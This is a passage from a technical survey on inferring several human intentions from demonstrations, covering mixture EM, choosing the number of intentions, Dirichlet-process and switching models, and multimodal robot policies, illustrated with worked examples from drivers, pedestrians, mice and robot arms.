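Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also tried seven learning methods in the M-step. The two that maximise a likelihood, their own method and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, worked best, as the derivation would suggest, since the M-step is a weighted maximum likelihood fit. The test was easy, though, because one person acted out all four driving styles and the styles were extreme, including one that tried to crash. Real drivers differ much less.

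### Acting before the intention is clear

After a short recording, a program may still be unsure which cluster a driver belongs to. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues derive a rule for this case. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. Its value under the reward rₖ of cluster k is the sum of d(s, a)rₖ(s, a) over all states and actions. If bₖ is the probability that the driver belongs to cluster k, the expected value is

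$$\sum_k b_k\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r_k(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\Big[\sum_k b_k r_k(s,a)\Big]$$

The best policy is therefore optimal for the average of the clusters' rewards or costs, weighted by cluster probability.

This still averages the costs, but it differs from fitting one cost to mixed data in two ways. First, the weights depend on the person. With the two costs from the example above, a new driver who keeps 1.2 m gets a weight of 0.9997 on the closer cluster, and the averaged cost has its minimum at 1.10 m. The pooled cost has its minimum at 2.15 m for everybody. Second, the averaged cost is as strong as the two costs it comes from, with a curvature of 4. The pooled cost has a curvature of only 0.89, so it is much weaker, as it was for the two preferred speeds.

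When the evidence is weak, the rule can still produce a compromise. If a driver keeps a 2.0 m gap, the closer cluster gets a weight of 0.78, and the best gap under the averaged cost is 1.56 m. Before the program has any observations, the best gap is 2.15 m. As with the preferred speeds, such a compromise is right if discomfort grows with the square of the difference.

At the pillar the same rule can cause a crash. Suppose EM has correctly sorted walkers into a right-hand group with cost 50(x − 1)² and a left-hand group with cost 50(x + 1)², where x is the distance from the pillar's centre. A robot walking with a new person gives each group a weight of one half. The average of the two costs is 50x² + 50, which is lowest at the centre of the pillar, even though EM separated the groups. As with the mean of the single Gaussian, the minimum leaves the pillar only when one group has more than 75%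 of the weight.

This failure occurs because the fitted costs have no feature for closeness to obstacles. If both costs had one, their average would too, and its minimum would stay outside the pillar. Where such features are missing, it is safer to follow the most probable component, as Bishop and Kretzschmar et al. did in their settings.

Another problem is the scale of the costs. Zhu and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward and the randomness of the person's choices by the same factor leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. A model with a fixed level of randomness therefore has to give a more consistent group a larger reward. If the close followers in the example had a spread of 0.1 m instead of 0.5 m, their cost would have a curvature of 100, compared with 4 for the others, and an equally weighted average would have its minimum at 1.18 m. The average would favour the close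 followers almost completely because they are more consistent, which does not necessarily mean that they care more.

The rule also treats the probabilities bₖ as fixed while the program acts. In practice, a car can wait and watch for a few seconds before committing, and the formula does not include the benefit of doing so.

### Partition functions in continuous control

On a small grid, a program can compute each trajectory's probability almost exactly. In continuous control it has to approximate the partition functions, and this affects EM more than it affects the fit of a single cost. For two components, the E-step depends on

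$$\ln\frac{r_{i1}}{r_{i2}} = \ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} - \big[c_1(\tau_i)-c_2(\tau_i)\big] - \big[\ln Z_1-\ln Z_2\big]$$

Fitting one cost requires only the gradient of ln Z, which can be estimated with samples from the model. Overestimating ln Z by the same amount for all weights does not change the fitted cost. The E-step, however, requires the value of ln Z, and an error in one component's ln Z shifts the responsibilities for every demonstration in the same direction. Langevin sampling, as Xu and colleagues use it, provides the gradient but not the value.

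The four drivers show what can happen. Suppose that the estimate of ln Z₁ is too high by 4 in every iteration. This makes the first component look about 55 times less probable than it is. An error of 0.04 per time step would have this effect over 100 steps. The results depend on the size of the error and on the starting point:

| Error in ln Z₁ | Starting centres | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 and 2.5 m | 1.10 and 3.20 m |
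| 2 | 1.5 and 2.5 m | 1.10 and 3.20 m |
| 4 | 1.5 and 2.5 m | One component at 2.15 m; the other's share shrinks to zero |
| 4 | 1.1 and 3.2 m | 1.10 and 3.17 m |

In the third row, EM ends with the pooled cost. The first component loses some of the responsibility for its two drivers in the first iteration. This reduces its share, which makes it lose more of that responsibility in the next iteration. An error that is equal in both components would cancel out.

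The Laplace approximation gives a value for each component, and it should be accurate enough for costs with one valley that are close to quadratic. But it ignores the difference in cost between two valleys, which can make EM fail. Suppose half the walkers prefer the left of the pillar and half prefer the right, and the two costs differ only in a constant penalty for passing on the wrong side. Every walk then has the same Laplace likelihood under both costs, so the responsibilities equal the shares and EM cannot separate the groups.

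### How much each recording has to show

Even with exact likelihoods, EM can't recover the separate costs if the recordings are too short. With one trip each, the evenly split toll-road drivers, with weights of +1 and −1, look the same as drivers with no preference. Many mixtures fit these data equally well, and the one EM finds depends on its starting point. With two trips each, 61% of the drivers would take the same road both times, compared with 50% if nobody had a preference, so the data begin to show that the drivers differ.

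Zhu and colleagues give a general condition for finite environments whose workings are known. Their model combines each of K rewards with each of H temperatures, which set how randomly a person chooses among actions. If every state can be reached from every other and the rewards are on a common scale, then recordings of at least 2KH|S| − 1 actions each determine the rewards, the temperatures and the shares, where |S| is the number of states. That is three actions per person for two rewards, one temperature and a single state, and 639 for two rewards and two temperatures on their test grid of 80 squares. The condition is sufficient, but shorter recordings may also work.

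Their simulations also show that recording length matters. With recordings of 10 actions, adding more training trajectories improved the reward estimates but hardly helped to classify new trajectories. Longer recordings improved both. Identifying a particular person's intention therefore requires a long recording of that person, however many other people the data set contains.

If everyone in the model has the same temperature, a careful driver and an erratic one with identical preferences appear to have different preferences. Zhu and colleagues generated data from two rewards and two temperatures, and compared their model, which has separate temperatures, with a mixture of four rewards that share one temperature. Despite its extra rewards, the shared-temperature mixture predicted new trajectories slightly worse in the typical run, by about 0.9 nats per trajectory of 500 actions and 2.2 nats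 per trajectory of 1,000.

### Where EM starts

EM climbs from its starting point to a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the highest. The simplest failure occurs when all the components start with the same cost. In the four-driver example, if both centres start at 2.15 m, each component's responsibility for every driver equals its share. Both centres then stay at 2.15 m, and the mixture reproduces the averaging of a single cost. Random starting points avoid that exact tie but can lead to other poor solutions. If the fit also adjusts the spread, one component may shrink onto a single driver, which raises the likelihood without limit but gives no information about preferences.

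Snoswell and colleagues proposed a warm start that uses clustering to initialize EM. Their method adds up the features along each demonstration, groups the resulting vectors with an algorithm such as k-means, and sets the initial shares in proportion to the group sizes. For the initial rewards, it either fits one reward to each group or uses the group's average feature vector as the weights. EM then runs as usual.

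They prove a bound for the second version. Let δ be the proportion of demonstrations in each group that are untypical or misplaced. The first EM iteration then changes the responsibilities by a total of less than

$$\epsilon = 2\delta + (1-\delta)\,\frac{2(K-1)}{\beta+K-1}$$

on average per demonstration, where β grows exponentially with the distance between the groups in feature space. A misplaced demonstration can change by at most 2, which explains the first term. With three intentions, 5% misplaced demonstrations and β = 100, the bound is 0.14. The theorem says that EM starts close to a point where it would stop. That this point is also the right one follows only from the assumption that the groups are compact, well separated and mostly correct.

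To test the method, they built ElementWorld, a family of random grids in which a walker crosses from the bottom to the top through lanes of different materials, such as water or grass. Each of three intentions prefers one material. There were 100 unlabelled demonstrations, and each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. The figures are averages over 100 random grids, and lower is better throughout. Regret is the value lost by acting on the learned rewards, after the best matching of learned to true rewards. Clustering error is 0 when the demonstrations are grouped perfectly by intention.

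| Starting point | EM iterations | Time | Negative log-likelihood | Clustering error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 137 s | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clusters, fitted rewards | 3.4 | 33 s | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Clusters, average features | 5.1 | 22 s | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| True labels given | none | none | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Starting from clusters with fitted rewards did about as well as knowing the labels and took a quarter as long as a random start. Because the likelihoods in the table are nearly equal while the regrets are not, Snoswell and colleagues conclude that the problem has many local optima with similar likelihoods but very different reward quality.

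That conclusion may be too strong. The likelihoods vary a lot from one random grid to another, which hides differences between methods on the same grid. If the figures are averages per demonstration, as their size suggests, a gap of 0.4 adds up to 40 nats over the 100 test demonstrations. Running EM from many starting points on the same data and keeping the run with the highest likelihood could then work well. Zhu and colleagues build one reference reward from everybody's pooled choices, spread the starting rewards and temperatures around it, and keep the best run. They still report medians instead of means when they compare models, to limit the influence of runs that may have ended in poor local optima.

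The warm start helped less on real data. Snoswell and colleagues applied it to taxi journeys in Porto, on a road network with 292,604 segments, and used three components. Training took 198 minutes from a random start and 68 minutes from clusters with fitted rewards, with about the same likelihood. Starting from average features took 243 minutes, which they attribute to poorly separated groups. The groups probably overlap because the features of a taxi journey depend on the passenger's destination as well as the driver's preferences. In the fitted mixture, 85% to 90% of the drivers preferred roads with higher speed limits. Nobody knows the drivers' true intentions, so the experiment cannot show whether the recovered rewards are right.

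### Continuous states

Most of the experiments so far used finitely many states. The E-step is the hardest part of extending EM to continuous states, and recent work makes it easier by keeping the number of actions small. Zhu and colleagues extend their method to continuous states with finitely many actions and compute the necessary integrals by numerical quadrature, which adds up values at chosen points. Because there are few actions, the probability of each one is a fraction whose denominator is a short sum. Quadrature is practical only for a few state dimensions, since 10 points in each of six dimensions already makes a million points.

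Islam, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies*, used 142 continuous features. Their data came from students using a program that teaches probability. For each problem, the students chose whether to solve it alone, watch the solution, or work on it together with the program. The method, EM-EDM, alternates between computing responsibilities and energy-based distribution matching, which trains a neural network on the recorded data alone, without a simulator. The network gives each of the three actions a score, so the E-step needs a sum over only three terms. The partition function over all states, which is difficult to compute, enters only the M-step, where the method uses samples instead of computing it.

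They kept the 53 students whose test results improved most clearly or stayed high, and measured how often each model predicted a student's choice.

| Test | EM with several clusters | The same method with one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on 53 students | 79.5% | 73.7% |
| Training on 24 students, testing on 29 from a later year | 74.5% | 66.9% |

Allowing for several intentions helped in both tests, and somewhat more when the students came from another year. The fit produces one policy per cluster, which can predict choices in the same program but does not provide an explicit cost that a designer could use in a different one. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) builds on this method and also accounts for the quality of the demonstrations. Adding weaker demonstrations without ranking them by quality made the results worse.

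None of this covers a robot with continuous actions, where the denominator becomes an integral again. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) avoid the E-step in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method trains a network to place similar trajectories close together, clusters them once, and fits a reward to each cluster. Unlike with the warm start of Snoswell and colleagues, no later iteration can correct the clusters.

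They tested it on five simulated robots with continuous states and actions, using 100 demonstrations from each of three or six trained controllers per robot. For two of the robots, the groups were far enough apart that plain k-means with the right number of clusters sorted every trajectory correctly. On a two-link reaching arm, k-means agreed poorly with the true groups (0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the learned representation raised this to 0.84. Their main comparisons do not include EM, so they don't show how much its repeated reassignment would have added.

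Clustering by behaviour can split one intention into several clusters. For the reaching arm, the method found twelve clusters for six intentions because the arm can reach each target with its elbow bent either way. The true reward depended only on the position of the fingertip, but a reward fitted to one elbow position penalised the other. Taking the higher of the two rewards at each point gave a single reward with two optima. This combined reward was closer to the true reward than the reward for one elbow position, with distances of 0.54 and 0.71, where 0 is a perfect match.

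## How many intentions are there, and what if they change during a demonstration?

Expectation-maximization requires the number of costs, K, to be set in advance. K is unknown for most recordings, and it can't be chosen by maximizing their likelihood. A mixture with K + 1 costs can always match the best mixture with K costs by giving the extra cost a share of zero, so the highest likelihood never falls as K grows. It usually rises, because the extra cost can fit chance variation in the recordings.

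### Penalties and held-out recordings

One remedy is to charge for parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

$$\mathrm{BIC} = p\ln N - 2\ln L$$

where L is the highest likelihood, p the number of fitted parameters and N the number of observations. Lower is better. For the four drivers who kept gaps of 1.0, 1.2, 3.0 and 3.4 m, the figures are:

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
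|---|---|---|---|
| One cost, free spread | 2 | −5.92 | 14.6 |
| Two costs, fixed spread | 3 | −3.88 | 11.9 |
| Three costs, fixed spread | 5 | −3.88 | 14.7 |

The third cost gains nothing because one cost already fits each pair of drivers well.

The other remedy is to fit the model to some of the recordings and score it on the rest. A cost function that describes an accident of the first set will not improve the score on the second. Holding out all the recordings from some people tests whether the intentions occur in others, which holding out some runs from each person does not.

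Both remedies compare descriptions of behaviour, so they can select a K that doesn't match the number of intentions. Suppose every demonstrator has the same intention, but the model's cost function has slightly the wrong shape, and a second component with three more parameters would improve the fit by 0.01 nats per demonstration. BIC rejects the second component with 100 demonstrations but selects it with a little over 1,000, because the gain grows in proportion to N and the penalty only with log N.

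### Starting with too many

*Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) infers the tasks that a radar switches between. It sets K to a large number and merges the reward functions that lead to similar behaviour. Comparing behaviour makes more sense than comparing weights, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Instead of choosing K, the user has to choose a threshold for how similar two behaviours must be.

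Some methods perform poorly with too many components. Mone and colleagues tested Ess-InfoGAIL, an adversarial imitation method with a fixed number of categories, on a simulated hopping robot with three true behaviours. Agreement with the true groups, where 1 is perfect, was 1.00 with three categories, 0.58 with six and 0.42 with twelve. Mone and colleagues explain that the method has to use every category it has. In EM, a surplus cost function can instead copy another or lose its share, as the copies on the puddle grid did. Ess-InfoGAIL also did worse with too few categories: on a pushing arm with six behaviours, agreement was 0.90 with six categories and 0.74 with three.

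The paper's own method chooses the number of clusters by checking how stable the grouping remains as the resolution changes. It recovered the true groups exactly for three of the five robots.

### A prior that lets K grow

Bayesian methods can leave K open by putting a prior on the grouping itself. The usual choice is the Dirichlet process, which has a well-known picture called the Chinese restaurant process. Each demonstration is a guest, and all guests at a table share one cost. If M − 1 guests are already seated, M_k of them at table k, the next guest sits down with these probabilities:

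$$P(\text{table } k) = \frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new table}) = \frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}$$

The concentration parameter α sets how readily new tables open.

Suppose the four drivers sit in pairs at tables with preferred gaps of 1.1 and 3.2 m, and α = 1. A fifth driver has a prior probability of 2/5 for each table and 1/5 for a new one. The algorithm multiplies each probability by the density of the driver's gap at that table. For a new table, it averages this density over the prior on cost functions, here a Gaussian over the preferred gap with a mean of 2.5 m and a standard deviation of 1.5 m.

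If the fifth driver keeps 5 m, the density is 0.0012 at the second table, 0.072 at a new one and practically zero at the first. The products are 0.0005 and 0.0145, so the driver gets a new table with probability 97%. A driver who keeps 4 m is a closer call, and the result then depends strongly on α:

| α | New table for a gap of 4 m | New table for a gap of 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 75% |
| 1 | 27% | 97% |
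| 10 | 78% | over 99% |

The prior on the costs matters too. If its standard deviation is 15 m instead of 1.5 m, the driver who keeps a 4 m gap gets a new table only 6% of the time, because the wider prior spreads its probability over gaps that nobody keeps.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) combined the seating rule with inverse reinforcement learning. Its sampler proposes a table for each trajectory, drawing a reward from the prior if the table is new. It accepts the move if the trajectory is more likely under the proposed reward, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio of the proposed likelihood to the current one. It then shifts each reward by a small noisy step towards higher posterior probability. No step requires fitting a reward completely, and on a small grid the sampler converged much faster than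 EM.

Another simulation had three drivers on a three-lane highway. Two liked to go fast, one in the left lane and one in the right, and avoided collisions. The third drove slowly and hit other cars. Each driver provided three trajectories of 40 steps. The figures are averages over ten data sets.

| Method | Value lost | Clusters found | Value lost on a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit to each trajectory | 0.52 | none | 0.41 |
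| EM, K = 3 | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, K = 6 | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM did worst with the true number of clusters, K = 3, which Choi and Kim attribute to local optima. Extra clusters seem to have helped EM escape them. Fitting each trajectory separately also did better than EM with K = 3, so grouping drivers wrongly can give worse results than not grouping them.

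Choi and Kim's last test used the video game *Mario Bros*, with four players who each played three games. One player was good at everything, one collected coins, one killed enemies and one did neither. The sampler found five clusters. It grouped one of the coin collector's games with the all-round player's, which is the only error they count, but it also split the enemy killer's games into two clusters. The rewards for these two clusters both gave kills a weight of 1.00, but gave coins weights of −1.00 and −0.42. Simulated players following these rewards killed 2.8 and 1.9 enemies on average, and collected almost the same number of coins. Three games are too few to tell whether the enemy killer wanted something different in one of them or just played it differently. Even with 100 restarts, EM mixed up the players, both with four clusters and with eight.

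Bighashdel and colleagues replaced the weighted sums of features with neural networks. All intentions share the lower layers, and each has its own output layer. For each trajectory in turn, the algorithm computes the probability that it belongs to each existing intention or to a new one, then samples an assignment. It deletes any intention left without trajectories, then updates the network. The tests included two 32-by-32 grid worlds in which the reward depended on the colours of nearby objects and each demonstration had only 8 steps. The method lost less value than either EM or Choi and Kim's sampler, most clearly in these two worlds. In tests with one to six true intentions, versions with K fixed at 2 or 5 did worse than the adaptive method whenever K was wrong.

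The adaptive method worked best with α between 0.5 and 1 in a test with 48 demonstrations from three intentions. For 48 guests, the seating rule alone gives an average of 2.9 tables at α = 0.5 and 4.5 at α = 1, so the best values were those that already put the expected number of intentions close to the true one. Bighashdel and colleagues could find these values by comparing the results with the true rewards, which are unknown for real people. Choosing α is still a way of guessing K, but enough data can outweigh the guess.

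### One cost for each demonstration

Preferences such as following distance may vary smoothly across a population. If preferred speeds are spread evenly between 20 and 30 m/s, no number of intentions K is correct, and a method for selecting K will find more "kinds" of driver as recordings accumulate.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives each demonstration its own reward and its own degree of randomness. Both come from population distributions, which the algorithm learns from all the demonstrations together. The prior on rewards is a Dirichlet distribution over the values of different states. Despite its name, this prior does not group demonstrations as the Chinese restaurant process does.

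Suppose drivers' preferred gaps have a mean of 2.15 m and a standard deviation of 1 m across the population, and one driver's gap varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If we see her keep a gap of 1.2 m once, the best estimate of her preference is 1.39 m. If ten recordings average 1.2 m, it is 1.22 m. The more recordings we have of a driver, the less the estimate depends on the population mean.

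Borrowing information across drivers can bring back some of the averaging. If the drivers form two groups at 1.1 and 3.2 m, a prior with one peak pulls every driver's estimate towards 2.15 m, which is in neither group. The pull weakens as each driver's recordings accumulate, but a prediction for a new driver will still be centred between the groups. A mixture suits such a population better.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested their model in simulated random environments with one 50-step demonstration per task. It lost less value than a model that assumed a common reward, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. They drew the true rewards from a hierarchical model of the same kind, which favoured their method. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) calls inference in this model intractable even for toy-sized problems. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf approximated it by sampling, in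 environments such as a chain of five states.

### Intentions that switch

The models so far assume that each demonstration has one intention from start to finish. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, drop this assumption. In their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, each step follows one of K rewards, and the demonstrator chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their long-term value under that reward. The intention z_t at step t is a hidden state that follows a Markov chain:

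$$P(z_t = j \mid z_{t-1} = i) = \Lambda_{ij}$$

The chance of a switch thus depends only on the current intention, and not on how long it has lasted or what has happened.

The algorithm is a form of EM. The E-step runs forwards and backwards through each recording to find the probability of each intention at each step, and of each switch between intentions. The M-step sets Λ to the expected proportions of switches and refits each reward to the steps that probably belong to it. In a small environment with known dynamics, the M-step finds each reward by solving linear equations.

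The chain keeps a single odd action from being treated as a change of intention. Suppose there are two intentions, each with a 95% chance of continuing at every step, and a run of actions that are each twice as likely under the second intention as under the first. Switching to the second intention and back multiplies the probability by (0.05/0.95)², or 0.0028, compared with staying in the first. The run has to last nine steps before switching is the more likely explanation.

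Zhu and colleagues tested the method on ten thirsty mice and ten mice with free access to water as they moved through a dark maze with 127 possible positions for seven hours. They compared it with dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, which blends a few reward maps with smoothly changing weights. The switching model predicted held-out trajectories better for both groups, but it wasn't tested on held-out mice. BIC was lowest with two intentions. The thirsty mice headed first for the water and later for the entrance, and rarely switched back. The mice with free access to water first explored and then returned.

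In another experiment, nine mice chose between two water spouts, and the experimenters swapped the rewarded spout once a mouse was choosing well. Two and three intentions scored about equally well on BIC, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically. The mice chose correctly 86% of the time in the state labelled "exploitation", 64% in "disengaged" and 56% in "exploration". Zhu and colleagues regard the number of intentions, K, as a level of detail for the researcher to choose. They also warn that Dirichlet-process models of switching tend to create redundant states and jump rapidly between them.

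An alternative is to let the reward vary smoothly. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) does this by fitting weights that change over time, but it can recover the underlying rewards only when states and actions are discrete.

### Switching that depends on what happened

A Markov chain cannot represent a mouse that gives up after its fifth unrewarded attempt. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), or PRISM, replaces the chain with a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of its inputs so far. At each step, the network outputs a weight for every intention. Given these weights, the model treats the intentions at different steps as independent. An intention's responsibility at a step is therefore its weight times the probability of the action under that intention, divided by the sum of these products over all intentions.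 The M-step trains the network to predict the responsibilities and refits the rewards as before.

The first test used a five-by-five grid in which a simulated walker met barriers on the way to a goal. Each barrier raised the chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. The three methods below fitted 1,024 trajectories.

| Method | Value error, heading for the goal | Value error, giving up |
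|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two intentions | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, two intentions | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

PRISM was the best at predicting held-out trajectories and at recovering the rarer intention, but a single reward described the main one slightly better.

The second test used 238 trajectories from the thirsty mice and found three intentions: water, home and exploration. The third used BridgeData V2, a set of recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely. The experimenters reduced the camera images to 2,048 states and the continuous actions to 32, and fitted four intentions that match recognisable phases: approaching or leaving an object, gripping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. One person goes through these phases in a single task, whereas the averaging at the pillar comes from separate ways of doing the task, but a model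 with one reward would still blend the phases.

Held-out likelihood did not determine K in either data set. The figures are log-likelihoods, and higher is better.

| K | Mouse maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The experimenters chose three intentions for the mice and four for the robot arm. With five or more intentions for the arm, the segments became too short to interpret and corresponded to brief gripper movements.

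Part of the steady rise in likelihood may come from how PRISM computes it. In the experiments with discrete states, the network's input at each step includes the action that the model then scores. The maze has four actions, so a model with four intentions could have each intention favour a different action everywhere. The network could then select the intention that matches the action in its input, and the model would score almost perfectly without learning anything about what the mice want. The recovered maps of the maze look sensible, so the model did learn more than this shortcut. But the score does not measure how well the model predicts actions it has not seen, so it is weak evidence for choosing K or for ranking PRISM above methods that do not take the current action as input.

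### What the recordings cannot settle

Even with unlimited recordings of the same kind, the number of modes may not equal the number of intentions, because different intentions can produce the same behaviour. One driver may avoid the toll road because of the price and another because she dislikes driving fast. Both take the free road every time, so no algorithm can tell their intentions apart until the price or the speed limit changes.

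Two costs can also give the same total for every walk in a data set. Suppose they are identical except that one adds 3 units for entering the left half of a room and subtracts 3 for leaving it. If all the recorded walks start and end on the right, the additions and subtractions cancel, and the data can't distinguish the two costs. The extra term would still discourage a walk that ends on the left.

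The opposite mistake is to infer two intentions from one cost with two optima. The reaching arm has twelve clusters, two elbow positions for each of six intentions. Mone and colleagues regard these clusters as a more detailed description because they count a strategy as part of a mode. That description helps someone who wants to choose the elbow position, but it overstates the number of goals.

At the pillar, a single cost function with two minima and a mixture of two one-sided cost functions can predict the same walks. The single function needs three parameters: the distance from the pillar, the width of the lanes and the preference for a side. The mixture needs five if each group has its own distance and lane width. With 100 walkers, BIC favours the single function by 9.2 points even if the walkers belong to two groups.

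Noise can also make one intention look like several. If most walkers follow a path closely and a few are distracted, a mixture of Gaussians fits better with a narrow component and a wide one, both centred on the same path.

### Recordings that separate the cases

Repeated runs by the same person are the most direct evidence of how many intentions there are. Distinguishing the evenly split toll-road drivers (weights of +1 and −1) from a population without preferences, at odds of about 20 to 1, takes two trips each from about 130 drivers, but ten trips each from only about six. Repeated runs also help identify clusters caused by noise. If everyone's runs fall into the narrow and wide clusters in the same proportions, the clusters don't correspond to different kinds of people. If some people's runs always fall into the wide cluster, those people are more erratic and need their own level of randomness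 rather than their own cost function.

A changed obstacle tests whether people will give up their side. Suppose that half the walkers pass the pillar on each side, either because nobody has a preference or because each half prefers its own side by 5 units. The two populations look alike until something changes:

| Recording | No preference | Two groups with opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Original pillar: share passing on the right | 50% | 50% |
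| Two walks by one person: both on the same side | 50% | 99% |
| Left route made 2 units costlier: share passing on the right | 88% | 52% |

Varying the starting state helps separate preference from convenience. A demonstrator who cares only about the fingertip will usually leave the elbow of the reaching arm bent whichever way it started. One who wants the elbow up will straighten an arm that starts bent downwards and bend it the other way, if the preference is worth the effort. Starting walkers slightly to the left of the pillar works the same way.

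## How do latent-variable, diffusion and flow policies keep the behaviours apart?

A robot that only has to repeat demonstrated behaviour in a familiar scene can learn a policy directly by behavioural cloning, without a cost function, provided that the policy can produce different actions in the same state. Mixture density networks do this by outputting several Gaussians. Most later methods give the network an extra random input, so that different draws lead to different actions. Latent-variable policies use a latent code, often only a few numbers long, while diffusion and flow policies use noise with as many numbers as the action.

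### One draw for the whole walk

Suppose a code z can mean "left" or "right", and the policy π(a | s, z) steers accordingly. If the robot draws the code once, at the start, the policy's contribution to the probability of a trajectory is

$$\sum_z p(z)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t,z)$$

If the robot draws a new code at every step, the sum moves inside the product:

$$\prod_t\sum_z p(z)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z)$$

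The first expression is a mixture of whole walks. The second also gives probability to a step left followed by a step right, a sequence no demonstrator took. Both give the same probabilities for the first action, so testing that action alone cannot distinguish them.

Suppose a robot starts on the centre line, has ten steps to get past the pillar, and moves 0.1 m sideways in each step. It clears the pillar if it ends up more than 0.5 m from the centre line.

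| Codes drawn during the approach | Walks that hit the pillar |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 89% |

These figures assume that the robot ignores its current position. If people who have moved a little to the left always continue left, the state determines the direction after the first step, and later draws cause no problems. Real tasks lie somewhere between these cases.

Modern policies usually predict an action chunk, a sequence of future actions that the robot carries out in whole or in part before it observes the scene again. The policy samples once per chunk, so the robot keeps to one mode while it carries out those actions, but the next chunk can follow a different mode. *SEAM* (2026) describes this problem in policies that start each chunk from fresh noise and calls it multimodal bifurcation. Longer chunks need fewer samples, but the robot takes longer to react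 to its own errors. In Datres and colleagues' robot benchmarks, policies typically did best when they predicted about ten actions and carried out two to five of them.

Commitment to a mode is not always the main reason action chunks help. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested policies on 90 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. A policy that computed a new action at every step from an older observation did as well as one that carried out whole chunks. However, their policies showed no significant multimodality on these tasks, so a robot had little opportunity to switch between modes.

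*ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) provides better evidence on redrawing. Its program clusters the demonstrated hand paths into at most 32 modes without labels. It then trains a small network to recognise decision points, the states where demonstrations split, and to predict the probability of each mode there. At the first decision point of a run, the program draws a mode and feeds it to the action network until the run ends.

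Yang tested two versions of his method on Franka Kitchen, a simulation in which a robot arm completes four subtasks, such as opening a microwave, in varying orders. Both versions used the same trained networks and committed to a mode in every run, but the older one also drew a new mode whenever the arm seemed to have stalled, about four times per run. The older version completed all four subtasks in about 23% of runs, while the version that kept its first choice completed them in 45%. The strongest existing method he ran, Behavior Transformer (BeT), reached 29%. Yang identified the redrawing as the cause of the older version's lower score only after seeing the results. His diffusion and flow policies also scored far below published figures, so he bases his claims only on the comparison with BeT.

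The program should commit to a randomly chosen mode only when the state doesn't already determine the right one, so a gate checks how evenly the probability is spread over the modes. The older gate divided the entropy of the mode probabilities by ln M, where M is the number of clusters, and committed if the result was at least 0.5. With 30 clusters, an even choice between two of them scores only ln 2 / ln 30 = 0.20, so the program doesn't commit even though both modes are equally likely. Yang lowered the threshold to ln 2 / ln M where that is below 0.5. In a two-route task with varied starting positions and a new observation at every step, this cut route switches from 1.38 to 0.35 per run and raised success from 74% to 91%. He chose the new threshold using data from the same task, so these results may overstate the improvement. With 100 demonstrations instead of 400, the program committed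 in only 2% of runs.

### Three ways to learn a code

Yang's clusters come from a separate step before training. Other methods learn the code together with the policy. The oldest of the three main ones extends generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to fool a classifier. If a designer merely adds a code to the policy's inputs, the policy can ignore it. Li, Song and Ermon (2017) prevented this in *InfoGAIL* by training a second network, Q, to guess the code from the behaviour, and rewarding the policy when the guess is good. This raises a lower bound on the mutual information between code and trajectory, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

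$$I(z;\tau)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(z\mid\tau)\big]+H(z)$$

Here H(z) is the entropy of the code, which is ln 2 = 0.69 nats for two equally likely values. If behaviour does not depend on the code, Q can do no better than chance and the bound is at most zero. If Q is right 90% of the time and its confidence matches its accuracy, the bound is 0.37 nats. Any visible difference in behaviour can increase this term, so the code could separate fast walks from slow ones instead of left from right. Training also requires running the policy, and tests of Ess-InfoGAIL showed that the number of code values matters.

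The second method, the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), needs only the recordings. It has three parts:

- The encoder q(z | a, s) sees the state and the demonstrated action, and outputs a distribution over codes.
- The decoder f(z, s) sees the state and a code, and reconstructs the action.
- The prior p(z | s) supplies the code once the robot is on its own, when there is no demonstrated action to encode. It is often a standard Gaussian.

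Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty with weight β:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|f(z,s)-a|\,\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid a,s)\,\|\,p(z\mid s)\big)\big]$$

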